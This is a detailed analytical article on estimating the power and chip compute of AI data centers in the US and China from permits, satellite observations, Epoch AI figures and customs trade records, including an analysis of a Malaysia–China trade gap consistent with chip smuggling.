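Operators have often bought enough backup generators to carry a data center's full load, so an analyst could get a fair estimate of peak power by adding up the capacities of the generators listed in its air permit. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

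At the Abilene data center, the operating gas plant could carry only 30% of the planned 1.2 gigawatts, so an estimate based on the plant's capacity would be far too low. Floodlight reports that the permits also allow 62 diesel generators, so counting only turbines or only diesel units would miss part of the backup.

It isn't clear that the turbines are only for backup. Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reported that the permit application described them as "primary and backup power". Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) says they will ultimately serve as backup in place of diesel generators. Both descriptions may be true at different times. Two buildings at 147 megawatts each need 294 megawatts at full load, more than the original substation's 200-megawatt rating. ENR's *Digging Deeper* reports that Crusoe added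 the gas plant because that substation was too small for the project.

Primary generation adds to the grid supply, whereas backup generation only replaces it during an outage, so the distinction affects the capacity estimate. Adding the gas plant's capacity to that of the grid connection would give 195 megawatts per building, which is higher than all six of Epoch AI's values.

Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* suggests that the turbines may have powered training at first, because training doesn't need the same guarantee of uninterrupted service as inference. If so, a site built for training could need less backup power than one serving users, and analysts could infer less about its size from its backup generators.

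Permits can also arrive in stages. A year after obtaining the first ones, Abilene's developers applied to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. Global Energy Monitor lists the additional gas capacity as 1,398 megawatts, in pre-construction. An estimate based only on the first permits would have been too low for the campus. Some of the new turbines may be for the adjacent 900-megawatt site that Microsoft took on after OpenAI dropped its plan to expand, so including the pending permits could overstate the capacity of OpenAI's part.

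### Chinese records

China also requires large projects to undergo an energy-conservation review, which considers their expected annual energy use. Dividing that figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average power. For example, a hypothetical data center approved for 876 million kilowatt-hours a year would average 100 megawatts. If it drew 60–80% of its capacity on average, as Epoch AI estimates for the sites it covers, its total capacity would be 125 to 167 megawatts. Because the approved amount is a forecast, this calculation estimates planned capacity.

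Environmental assessments can describe a project's buildings and generators, and local completion filings can show that a phase is finished. Cottier and Bye used one such filing for Huawei's site at Horinger. Grid companies and provincial governments announce projects. Listed operators report capacity to investors, often for the whole company rather than for each site.

Published estimates seldom cite as many of these records for a Chinese site as for Abilene. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the IT power of a campus in Inner Mongolia, run by the Chinese operator VNET, at 221 megawatts. It bases its timeline on satellite images, the cooling model, and the availability and efficiency of chips. It sets each building's starting date at three months after the building looked structurally complete. It cites no permit or substation rating, and marks ByteDance as the "speculative" owner and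 user of the chips. Permits or substation ratings may exist that Epoch AI did not use, but without them there is little to check the estimate against.

VNET's plans don't show how much capacity is operating. The campus is part of a project to build 10 gigawatts by 2036, about 45 times what Epoch AI thinks was operating at Ulanqab in October 2026. Epoch AI projects only 700 megawatts for the campus in late 2027.

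The United States is more open, but not fully. Floodlight found that developers often require local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Texas grants minor air permits without public notice. *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, from the independent dataset lli-radar, describes the public record of ERCOT's large-load interconnection queue as slides with aggregate figures. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of data centers in the queue, and those that don't disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The advantage in the United States is that several documents from different bodies cover the same site, so an analyst can catch a mistake in one by reading another.

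### From national electricity to AI capacity

Few records cover individual sites, and national totals show only that China has enough electricity for large-scale AI computing. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centers will need up to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, equal to about 2.5% of China's average power generation. This implies a Chinese average of roughly 1,200 gigawatts.

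ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's figures for Ulanqab imply about 560 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, 2.8 million H100e would need 5 gigawatts of IT power, or 7 gigawatts in total with a peak PUE of 1.4. That is about 0.6% of China's average generation, and the share used within China would be smaller because ChinaTalk's estimate includes chips abroad. Even if less efficient chips needed three times as much power, they would use less than 2% of generation, so an increase in China's electricity supply would not by itself show that it had more AI chips.

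Total data center power gives a tighter ceiling. Data centers used 2.7% of China's electricity in 2020, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study of China's program to move computing to its western regions. The same share of 1,200 gigawatts would be about 32 gigawatts. If all of that powered chips like those at Ulanqab, it would support around 13 million H100e, more than four times ChinaTalk's estimate. This ceiling is still loose because most of those data centers do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites.

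Many data centers also stand partly empty. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34–41% of racks in use in three western clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei. Many western data centers were storing data instead of computing. Local officials could gain subsidies from construction, which is a reason to be wary of the capacity they announce. Zhongwei now pays builders only after they have found clients and installed equipment.

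China's official computing totals don't need to be converted from electricity, but converting them to a number of AI chips is even less reliable. In September 2024 the government put the capacity of the country's data centers at 268 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, using 32-bit numbers. Nvidia rates an H100 at 67 × 10¹² such operations per second on its general arithmetic units, and at about 495 × 10¹² on its AI units, which use a slightly less precise format. Dividing by the lower rate gives 4 million H100s, and dividing by the higher gives 540,000. The total also includes ordinary processors, so neither result is a count of AI chips alone.

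Even an exact figure for the electricity going to AI would leave computing power very uncertain, because some chips do much more computing per watt than others. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene work out to about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power, more than twice the rate at Ulanqab, because Abilene has newer Nvidia chips and Ulanqab probably has Huawei's Ascend 910C.

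## From megawatts to chips

Amazon's New Carlisle data center has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, a quarter more than the 824 megawatts at Stargate Abilene. But Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has more compute, 1,019,000 H100e against New Carlisle's 818,000. Amazon fills its data centers with its own Trainium chips, and on these figures New Carlisle gets about a third less compute per megawatt than Abilene gets from its Nvidia chips. To estimate a site's compute from its power, an analyst therefore has to know or guess which chips are inside.

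### The formula and the guess

Epoch AI converts power into a number of chips like this:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum draw of one chip alone, usually listed in the manufacturer's specifications. Server overhead is the power of a whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. IT overhead is the power of all the IT equipment divided by the power of the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates server overhead from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it covers both overheads with a single factor of 1.74, which it takes from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

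A chip that draws 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts with its share of the other equipment, so a hall with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 57,000 such chips. Multiplying that number by each chip's H100e gives the hall's compute.

If the owner has disclosed the number of chips, the same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate the power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes a stock market filing by SpaceX, which now owns that data center. The filing describes the first group of chips as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean server power and multiplies it by 1.14, which gives 239 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes this kind of estimate as more reliable than one based on cooling equipment, but harder to obtain.

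Even a disclosed chip count needs interpreting. "GB200" properly refers to a module with two chips, so 110,000 GB200s could mean 220,000 chips. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources usually use the name for a single chip, so it counted 110,000.

Nobody has disclosed which chips most sites use, so Epoch AI infers them from the owner and the opening date. It estimates which chips each large company was acquiring over time and assumes that a new building contains chips sold about one quarter earlier. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips.

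This rule can become circular, because some of the ownership estimates come from Epoch AI's own analysis of data centers. If an analyst inferred a company's chips from its buildings and then the buildings' chips from the company, the second estimate would not confirm the first. Epoch AI avoids this by using only ownership data from independent sources. The rule also works only if an owner's choice of chips is predictable, and Chinese AI developers often use whatever chips they can get. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was still using Western hardware to serve most of its models' output despite advances in Chinese chips.

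### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Guessing which chips a data center uses is safer at Huawei's Horinger campus than almost anywhere else in China, because Huawei makes AI chips and presumably fills its own data centers with them. Epoch AI leaves the North Zone, one of the campus's three zones, out of its AI estimate because the buildings there have so few cooling towers.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the following history for the whole campus. The power and compute figures are running totals for the buildings that Epoch AI considers operational.

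| Date | State of the site | IT power | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing starts in all three zones after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 is complete, Building 4 lacks some cooling towers, and Buildings 2 and 5 are shells | 0 | 0 |
| June 8–11, 2025 | Fans are turning at Building 1; Building 5 still lacks cooling and generators | 42 MW | 19,000 |
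| March 5, 2026 | Water vapour rises from Building 1; Building 4 has its cooling towers but a crane stands over it | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 4 and cars are parked in front | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| June 7, 2026 | Building 2 is complete but has construction equipment around it | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 5, Building 6 is under construction, and work on Building 3 has not begun | 170 MW | 81,000 |

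The turning fans suggest that Buildings 1, 4 and 5 are running, but not that they are at full capacity. Epoch AI adds each building's whole estimated load on a single date, although Huawei may install the servers over months.

Building 4 started running much later than its appearance suggested. By June 2025 workers had mostly finished the paving and landscaping around it, and only the missing cooling towers showed that it wasn't ready. An analyst who didn't notice they were missing and allowed three months for installing servers would have counted the building as running in September 2025, eight months too early.

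The 170 megawatts is also less than the cooling equipment could support. Cottier and Bye used the fans and cooling units of four buildings (the three that are running and Building 2) to estimate 286 megawatts for the four. Epoch AI then multiplied by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district that contains the campus. This gives 216 megawatts for the four buildings and 170 for the three running ones. If every rack were in use, those three would have about 225 megawatts and 107,000 H100e.

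That 76% is an average for the district, and satellite images of the roofs can't show how full Huawei's own buildings are. They could be fuller than their neighbours because Chinese companies are short of AI computing, or emptier because Huawei can't make chips fast enough.

To estimate which chips each building holds, Cottier and Bye compared the opening dates with estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month lag between sale and use. They estimated that the first building holds mostly Ascend 910Cs with some older 910Bs, and that the later buildings hold only 910Cs. The total is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs come to about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to roughly 81,000.

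The value of 0.76 is a 910C's speed with 16-bit numbers divided by an H100's. Epoch AI compares the chips this way because a 910C can't calculate directly with the 8-bit floating-point numbers that most frontier training runs use. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but a 910C would have to do the same training run with 16-bit numbers. For such a run, a 910C equals only about 0.38 of an H100, and Horinger's 81,000 H100e would fall to about 41,000.

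Epoch AI's 90% interval for the Horinger site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, nearly a fourfold range. Cottier and Bye consider their central estimate plausible because it would require only 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold. This check would expose a wildly excessive estimate, but it can't rule out twice as many chips, which would still be less than a quarter of the supply.

The forecast to 2028 covers two more buildings. A local government announced that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allows three months to install the servers, so it expects the building to open in late December and bring the site to 216 megawatts and 104,000 H100e. It expects Building 6 in February 2028, averaging an estimate based on the roughly two years that earlier buildings took with one based on the 550 days it estimates for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu.

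Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 chips from Huawei's new Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes that the chips will be 950DTs, the version with faster memory, and that they will again fill 76% of the space. The whole site would then have 351 megawatts and 141,000 H100e. One unconfirmed report mentions a second phase with as many as 50 buildings, which the forecast doesn't include.

On these figures, power would more than double from today's level while compute would grow by only 74%. Building 6 would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, so each added megawatt would provide a little over half as much compute as the site now gets per megawatt. This is because a 950DT counts as only about half an H100, less than the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the new chip's silicon smaller so that fewer chips would be defective. However, the 950DT can use 8-bit floating-point numbers, so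 in a training run that needs them it would be worth 0.5 H100s, compared with 0.38 for a 910C. Some of the 950DT's apparent disadvantage therefore comes from the way H100e treats the older chip.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with Colossus 2 in Memphis, which they describe as the world's largest AI data center. They use the figures from Epoch AI's August update:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share |
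|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power and does 41% as much computing per megawatt, which gives it 7% of the compute. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 2.3 times the performance per watt of Huawei's system of 384 linked 910Cs. In Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 does about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger, so the chips and their servers explain nearly all of the gap.

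Comparing the two sites by power would therefore overstate Horinger's compute relative to Colossus 2 by a factor of two and a half. Even the 7% is probably too high for training. Counting each 910C as 0.38 H100e would give Horinger just under 4% of Colossus 2's compute, and Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to reach a smaller share of their theoretical speed because their software is less mature.

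Both shares have already fallen because Colossus 2 has kept growing, so percentages like these need a date. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e, so Horinger now has 14% as much power and 5.5% as much compute. In August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1,824,000 H100e in early 2027. If it then stopped growing, Horinger's 141,000 H100e a year later would still be less than 8% of that total.

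### Ulanqab's unknown tenant

Epoch AI estimates 123,000 H100e at VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, from 221 megawatts of IT power. This would make the campus larger than Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched widely for Chinese AI data centers and found only Ulanqab and Huawei's site at Wuhu likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The evidence for Ulanqab is weaker. Epoch AI thinks four buildings there opened between July and December 2025, but it inferred those dates from when each building looked complete and doesn't cite turning fans or vapour for any of them. It also doesn't mention lowering its estimate to account for empty racks. If Ulanqab had the same 76% occupancy as Horinger, its total would fall to about 93,000 H100e.

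VNET is a landlord, and its tenants may bring their own chips. It has described the campus as oriented towards large language models and able to handle training. Epoch AI speculates that the tenant may be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chinese tenants are hard to identify from company accounts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that the largest hyperscaler, or giant cloud company, leases a fifth of national data center capacity. It also notes that the biggest tenant doesn't file the annual report required of listed American companies, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.

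The tenant matters to an estimate of chips located in China only because Epoch AI has to infer which chips the site uses, and ByteDance has more choice than Huawei. Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's H20 as well as domestic chips in this period, and an H20 is worth only 0.15 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Ulanqab has only 910Cs. At 0.76 H100e each, that means about 162,000 chips, more than a quarter of the roughly 610,000 that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. One large customer could have bought that many, but it would be a very big share for an unconfirmed tenant.

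Epoch AI's figures also work out to about 560 H100e per megawatt at Ulanqab, but only about 480 at the Horinger buildings that supposedly contain only 910Cs. The chip can't explain this difference. Either Epoch AI allows less power for each chip at Ulanqab, or it counts each chip there as more than 0.76 H100e. At Ulanqab's rate, Horinger's 170 megawatts would provide 95,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

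### The same 170 megawatts with other chips

One way to test how much the guess about chips matters is to keep Horinger's power fixed at 170 megawatts and vary the chips assumed to be in the buildings.

EvoKernel Specs, a hardware specification site, lists 400 watts for the Ascend 910B in *昇腾 910B* and 700 watts for the Ascend 910C in *昇腾 910C*. It marks both figures as the vendor's claims. Epoch AI evidently allows more for a 910C. Its figures for Buildings 4 and 5 work out to about 1.57 kilowatts of IT power per chip, which implies a chip power of 900 watts at the usual overhead factor of 1.74. The table includes the 910C at both 700 and 900 watts. The Blackwell row uses the power and chip count disclosed for Colossus 2.

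| Chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, listed power | 0.70 kW | 244,000 | 0.32 | 79,000 |
| Ascend 910C, listed power | 1.22 kW | 140,000 | 0.76 | 106,000 |
| Ascend 910C, Epoch AI's allowance | 1.57 kW | 108,000 | 0.76 | 82,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, as at Colossus 2 | 2.17 kW | 78,000 | 2.53 | 198,000 |

Blackwell chips would give 2.4 times as much compute as 910Cs on Epoch AI's allowance. That difference is larger than the typical error in the power estimate, which Epoch AI puts within a factor of 1.4 in four cases out of five. The Blackwell estimate of 198,000 H100e is well above Epoch AI's 90% interval for Horinger, so the interval is useful only if the chips are Huawei's.

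Confusing the Ascend 910B with the 910C would badly distort a count of Huawei's chips but hardly affect a comparison of compute. The calculation using the 910B needs more than twice as many chips as Epoch AI's calculation using the 910C, but gives almost the same compute. This makes sense because a 910C has 64 processing cores and a 910B has 32, and the specification pages list the same 7-nanometre manufacturing process for both.

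The power assumed for each 910C affects the compute estimate more. At the listed 700 watts, the same buildings would hold 106,000 H100e, about 30% more than under Epoch AI's allowance. Epoch AI's higher allowance seems more realistic than the listed 700 watts with Nvidia's overhead, because Huawei's 384-chip system also has to power 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, while Nvidia links the 72 chips in its rack with copper wires.

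### Evidence that could identify the chips

The analyst needs evidence about something that differs between these cases, such as the number of chips or racks. A more exact power reading wouldn't separate them, since they all use 170 megawatts.

One such check is whether enough chips were available. Filling Horinger with 910Bs would take 244,000 of the 600,000 that Cottier and Bye estimate Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Huawei seems unlikely to have put two fifths of them in three buildings, two of which opened when it was mostly making newer chips. If Horinger were filled with Nvidia Blackwells instead, an analyst would have to explain how 78,000 restricted chips reached China and why Huawei would install a rival's product. Supply alone can't rule out Blackwells at Ulanqab, where the tenant might prefer Nvidia.

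The number of racks could distinguish Huawei's chips from Nvidia's. Huawei's system spreads 384 chips over 16 racks, so 108,000 910Cs would need about 4,500 racks. Nvidia puts 72 Blackwell chips in one rack, so 78,000 would need about 1,100 racks, plus some for the equipment that connects them. A floor plan, a photograph of the interior or an image taken before the roof went on might show which count is closer. This works only if the operator uses these standard systems. Cottier and Bye cite Huawei documents that describe "hypernode" servers at Horinger, designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggests such large linked systems.

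Company filings can identify a data center's chips directly, as SpaceX's did for Colossus 2. In China, tender documents sometimes name a server model, and journalists find people who know what a company has ordered. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. It intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

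That report relies on anonymous sources and describes a plan that depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips. Its chip count is still more useful for estimating compute than the site's planned gigawatt-scale power. At Horinger's present ratio of compute to power, a gigawatt would correspond to about 480,000 H100e. The reported 160,000 chips, at half an H100 each, come to about 80,000 H100e.

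## Chips and servers in customs records

TSMC manufactures most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, and they cross at least one border on the way to a data center. At each border, someone must declare to customs what the goods are and what they are worth. An analyst can use these declarations to estimate how much AI hardware a country has received without locating any data centers.

### What a declaration contains

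A customs declaration lists the goods, their quantity, weight and value, their origin and destination countries, and the companies sending and receiving them. Governments add up the declarations and publish monthly totals without the companies' names. The American totals go back to 1989 and break trade down by product, country and port of entry, according to AI Analytics' *CBP US Trade Statistics*.

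Customs officials identify products by HS code, an international number of six digits, to which countries can add digits of their own. No six-digit code covers AI hardware alone. Exporters declare it under several broader codes:

| HS code | What it covers | AI hardware in it | What else is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without screens |
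| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some AI servers and accelerator cards | Graphics cards for gaming, other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Boards with AI chips mounted on them | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8542 | Bare chips | AI chips not yet mounted on a board | Chips for phones, cars and washing machines |

Estimates of server imports depend on which customs codes are counted. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia classifies its products under 8471.50 and 8473.30. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade data site OEC, instead uses 8471.80 to represent servers and finds $35 billion of world imports in 2023. That total would miss anything Nvidia's customers declared under Nvidia's codes.

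Bare chips are the least useful of the four to search. The United States reported importing only $40 billion of chips in 2023, out of world chip exports of around $800 billion, although AEI, a Washington think tank, estimates that it uses about a quarter of the world's chips. Most of them arrive inside finished products, which have other codes. The totals also include so many cheap chips that they obscure the trade in AI chips. *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (James, 2026) reports that the value of China's chip exports nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, largely because memory prices rose, and that the average exported chip was still worth about a dollar.

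### Separating AI servers from ordinary computers

An AI server costs many times more than an ordinary one, so the average value per machine (the unit value) rises when a country starts importing AI servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives figures for one alleged smuggling scheme that work out to about $250,000 for a server with eight chips, or $31,000 per chip including its share of the server's cost.

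Suppose a country imports 20,400 machines under 8471.50 in one month, worth $200 million in total. The average is about $9,800, a price that perhaps none of the machines actually had. If ordinary machines cost $5,000 and AI servers $250,000, the analyst can solve for the number of AI servers:

AI servers = (total value − number of machines × ordinary price) ÷ (AI server price − ordinary price)

($200 million − 20,400 × $5,000) ÷ $245,000 = 400

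Only 2% of the machines are AI servers, but they account for half the value. The estimated number of AI servers is sensitive to both assumed prices. It would fall to about 235 if ordinary machines cost $7,000, or to about 250 if AI servers cost $400,000. Real prices vary at least that much. Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers in October 2026 worth about $407,000 each, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The 72 servers in The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) were worth about US$180,000 each, converted from Singapore dollars.

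Weight also helps distinguish AI servers from other computers. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight chips, weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $250,000 it would be worth roughly $1,900 per kilogram. A $600 laptop weighing 1.5 kilograms is worth $400 per kilogram. An expensive laptop can come close to the server's value per kilogram, but its value per item is about a hundredth of the server's, so an analyst who has both figures can tell the two apart.

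The trade route is a third clue, because AI servers are more likely to come from Taiwan, or from Mexico if the buyer is American, than from China. China accounted for 40.5% of world exports of data-processing machines in 2024, according to World Trade Atlas (2026), but most of these are ordinary computers. The widely used BACI trade database, which draws on UN data, puts Taiwan's exports in a group called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), so an analyst who wants figures for Taiwan alone has to use Taiwan's own statistics or those of its trading partners.

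More detailed national codes reduce the mixing. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to separate the ten-digit American codes for products used in AI infrastructure from all others. The AI group made up 23% of American imports in 2025 and had grown by 73% since 2023, while other imports had grown by 3%. This difference is good evidence that the sorting picked up the AI boom. But the group covers products used to build and run data centers, a much broader category than chips and servers, so Waugh's dollar totals can't be converted directly into compute.

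### From trade values to national shares

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer on October 27, 2026, and updated it on November 12. The explorer combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

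In its simplest form, a calculation from trade values to compute looks like this:

compute added = (imports − exports of AI hardware) ÷ price per H100e + domestic production for home use

A country's share is its result divided by the total for all countries. Subtracting exports is essential because the same chip can enter a country more than once. Waugh found that Mexico is a key American partner for both imports and exports of AI-related products. If an American company imports chips, sends them to Mexico for assembly and brings them back in servers, a count of gross imports would include them twice.

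The price per H100e causes more trouble, because Chinese buyers have paid for very different chips. *Diversion and resale* contains enough prices to show how much this matters:

| Hardware | Value | Compute | Price per H100e | Compute per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20s that China imported before the 2025 ban | $18 billion | 220,000 H100e | $82,000 | 12,000 H100e |
| H100s in one alleged diversion case | $140 million | 5,600 H100e | $25,000 | 40,000 H100e |
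| Mixed chips, half of them B200s, in another case | $2.5 billion | 141,000 H100e | $18,000 | 56,000 H100e |

A billion dollars buys more than four times as much compute when spent on the mixed chips as when spent on H20s. An analyst who applied one world price to every country would therefore greatly overstate the compute China got from its H20 imports. Customs totals don't list chip models, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as company accounts and the dates of export rules, to choose the right price.

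One way to check national chip totals is to add them up and compare the sum with worldwide shipments. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes an Epoch AI dataset of those shipments. A sum far above the worldwide figure would suggest double counting, and one far below it would suggest missing trade.

The 10% estimate for China also fits Epoch AI's smuggling report, which estimates that smuggled compute makes up about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Those figures imply that China had about 9% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because Isabel Juniewicz worked on both estimates.

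The 72% for the United States measures something different from another Epoch AI figure, that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The imports explorer counts chips by location, while Epoch AI's Chip Owners explorer divides estimated sales among owners, using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. A Microsoft server in Malaysia therefore counts as American only in the Chip Owners explorer.

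AEI notes that UN trade data treat Hong Kong as separate from mainland China, so a shipment from one to the other counts as an export. This makes China's share harder to measure, because the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would count as Hong Kong's imports rather than China's.

### The Malaysia gap

When goods pass from one country to another, both governments record the trade. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics, and a large difference between them can be a sign of smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the records for servers in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

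Smuggling would explain why the shortfall is on Malaysia's side. An exporter sending restricted chips to China has good reason to misdescribe them or name another destination. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so the Chinese buyer has less reason to hide them.

But mirror statistics often differ for innocent reasons. Timing is the easiest to rule out. A server that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear in China's total for the two years but not in Malaysia's. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a month's delay would explain a gap of about that size. For timing to explain all $3.2 billion, Malaysia would have had to export that much to China shortly before 2024 began. OEC puts Malaysia's worldwide computer exports in 2023 at $5.16 billion, of which $463 million went to China.

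Differences in valuation can't explain the gap either. Exporters usually declare the price of goods at the port of departure, and importers add freight and insurance. Even a generous 10% for these would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to only $0.66 billion. A middleman's markup could add more, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled servers sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But even if Malaysian exporters had declared the manufacturer's price and Chinese importers twice as much, $0.6 billion would become $1.2 billion, less than a third of what China recorded.

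Re-exports are goods that a country imports and then sends abroad largely unchanged. Malaysia's statistical office publishes them separately from exports of goods made at home (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2025). If the $0.6 billion covered only Malaysian-made servers, adding re-exports could close much of the gap, so the comparison has to use total exports.

Goods in transit are harder to check, because they can pass through a free trade zone without entering either of those series. Both seizures described above took place in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. But a server made in Taiwan is still of Taiwanese origin if it only changes planes in Malaysia, and a correct Chinese declaration would list Taiwan as the origin. Transit could therefore explain why an export is missing from Malaysia's records, but not why China would record the server as Malaysian.

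Country-of-origin rules are the best innocent explanation for a mismatch between two countries' trade records. Importers generally record where goods were made, while exporters record the last destination they know of. Suppose a factory in the Malaysian state of Johor assembles a server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it to a buyer in Shenzhen. Malaysia correctly records an export to Hong Kong, and China correctly records an import from Malaysia. If the server contained H20s and crossed the border before April 2025, the sale could also have been legal.

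According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese company Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor in 2023, and Super Micro's new plant there started shipping at the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month.

In 2023, Malaysia exported $609 million of computers to Hong Kong and $681 million to Singapore. Two years at that rate would total about $2.6 billion, which is less than the $3.2 billion gap even if every machine had gone on to China. But the new factories could have raised exports well above the 2023 rate, so shipments through Hong Kong and Singapore could still explain the gap.

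Two further checks could help explain the gap. One is whether Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore rose by as much as China's imports from Malaysia. The other is whether China's imports of Malaysian servers dropped sharply in spring 2025, after the United States began requiring a licence for H20 exports to China that April. They should have dropped if legal H20 servers had produced the gap.

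Some smugglers on this route misdescribe servers. The exporters in the two Malaysian cases declared them as "electric components" and "computer components", so the server total would have missed them even if the exports had been recorded. Malaysian officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. In a separate case, a spokesman for the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*). These cases prove that smugglers use this method and route, but they are weak evidence of scale, since the two seizures together were worth about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap.

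The tests support Juniewicz's careful wording that the gap is "consistent with" large-scale smuggling. Timing and valuation can't explain the gap, but trade through Hong Kong could account for a substantial part of it. The amount of computing power involved also depends on which chips the servers contained. If the whole $3.2 billion was smuggled hardware at the prices in the two diversion cases above, it would amount to 130,000–180,000 H100e, roughly a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If the servers contained H20s, the total would be only about 39,000 H100e.

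Smuggling through Malaysia could also be larger than the gap, because a server that both the exporter and the Chinese importer misdescribed would be missing from both countries' totals. Malaysia's government can see the exporters' names and could investigate further. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported in November that it would do so with help from customs and enforcement agencies.

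### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in spring 2025

Malaysia, a possible transit point for hardware going to China, imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes) from Taiwan in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The 3,400% increase is relative to 2023. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives a total of $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024.

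These two reports aren't independent, because both rely on an X post by @kakashiii111, who had read the figures in Taiwan's official statistics. "GPU" may also be the wrong label for these goods. For an earlier article, Tom's Hardware used public data from Taiwan's trade agency, which show only the four-digit heading 8471. That heading includes everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive servers. The two outlets' figures for March don't match, perhaps because they cover different sets of codes.

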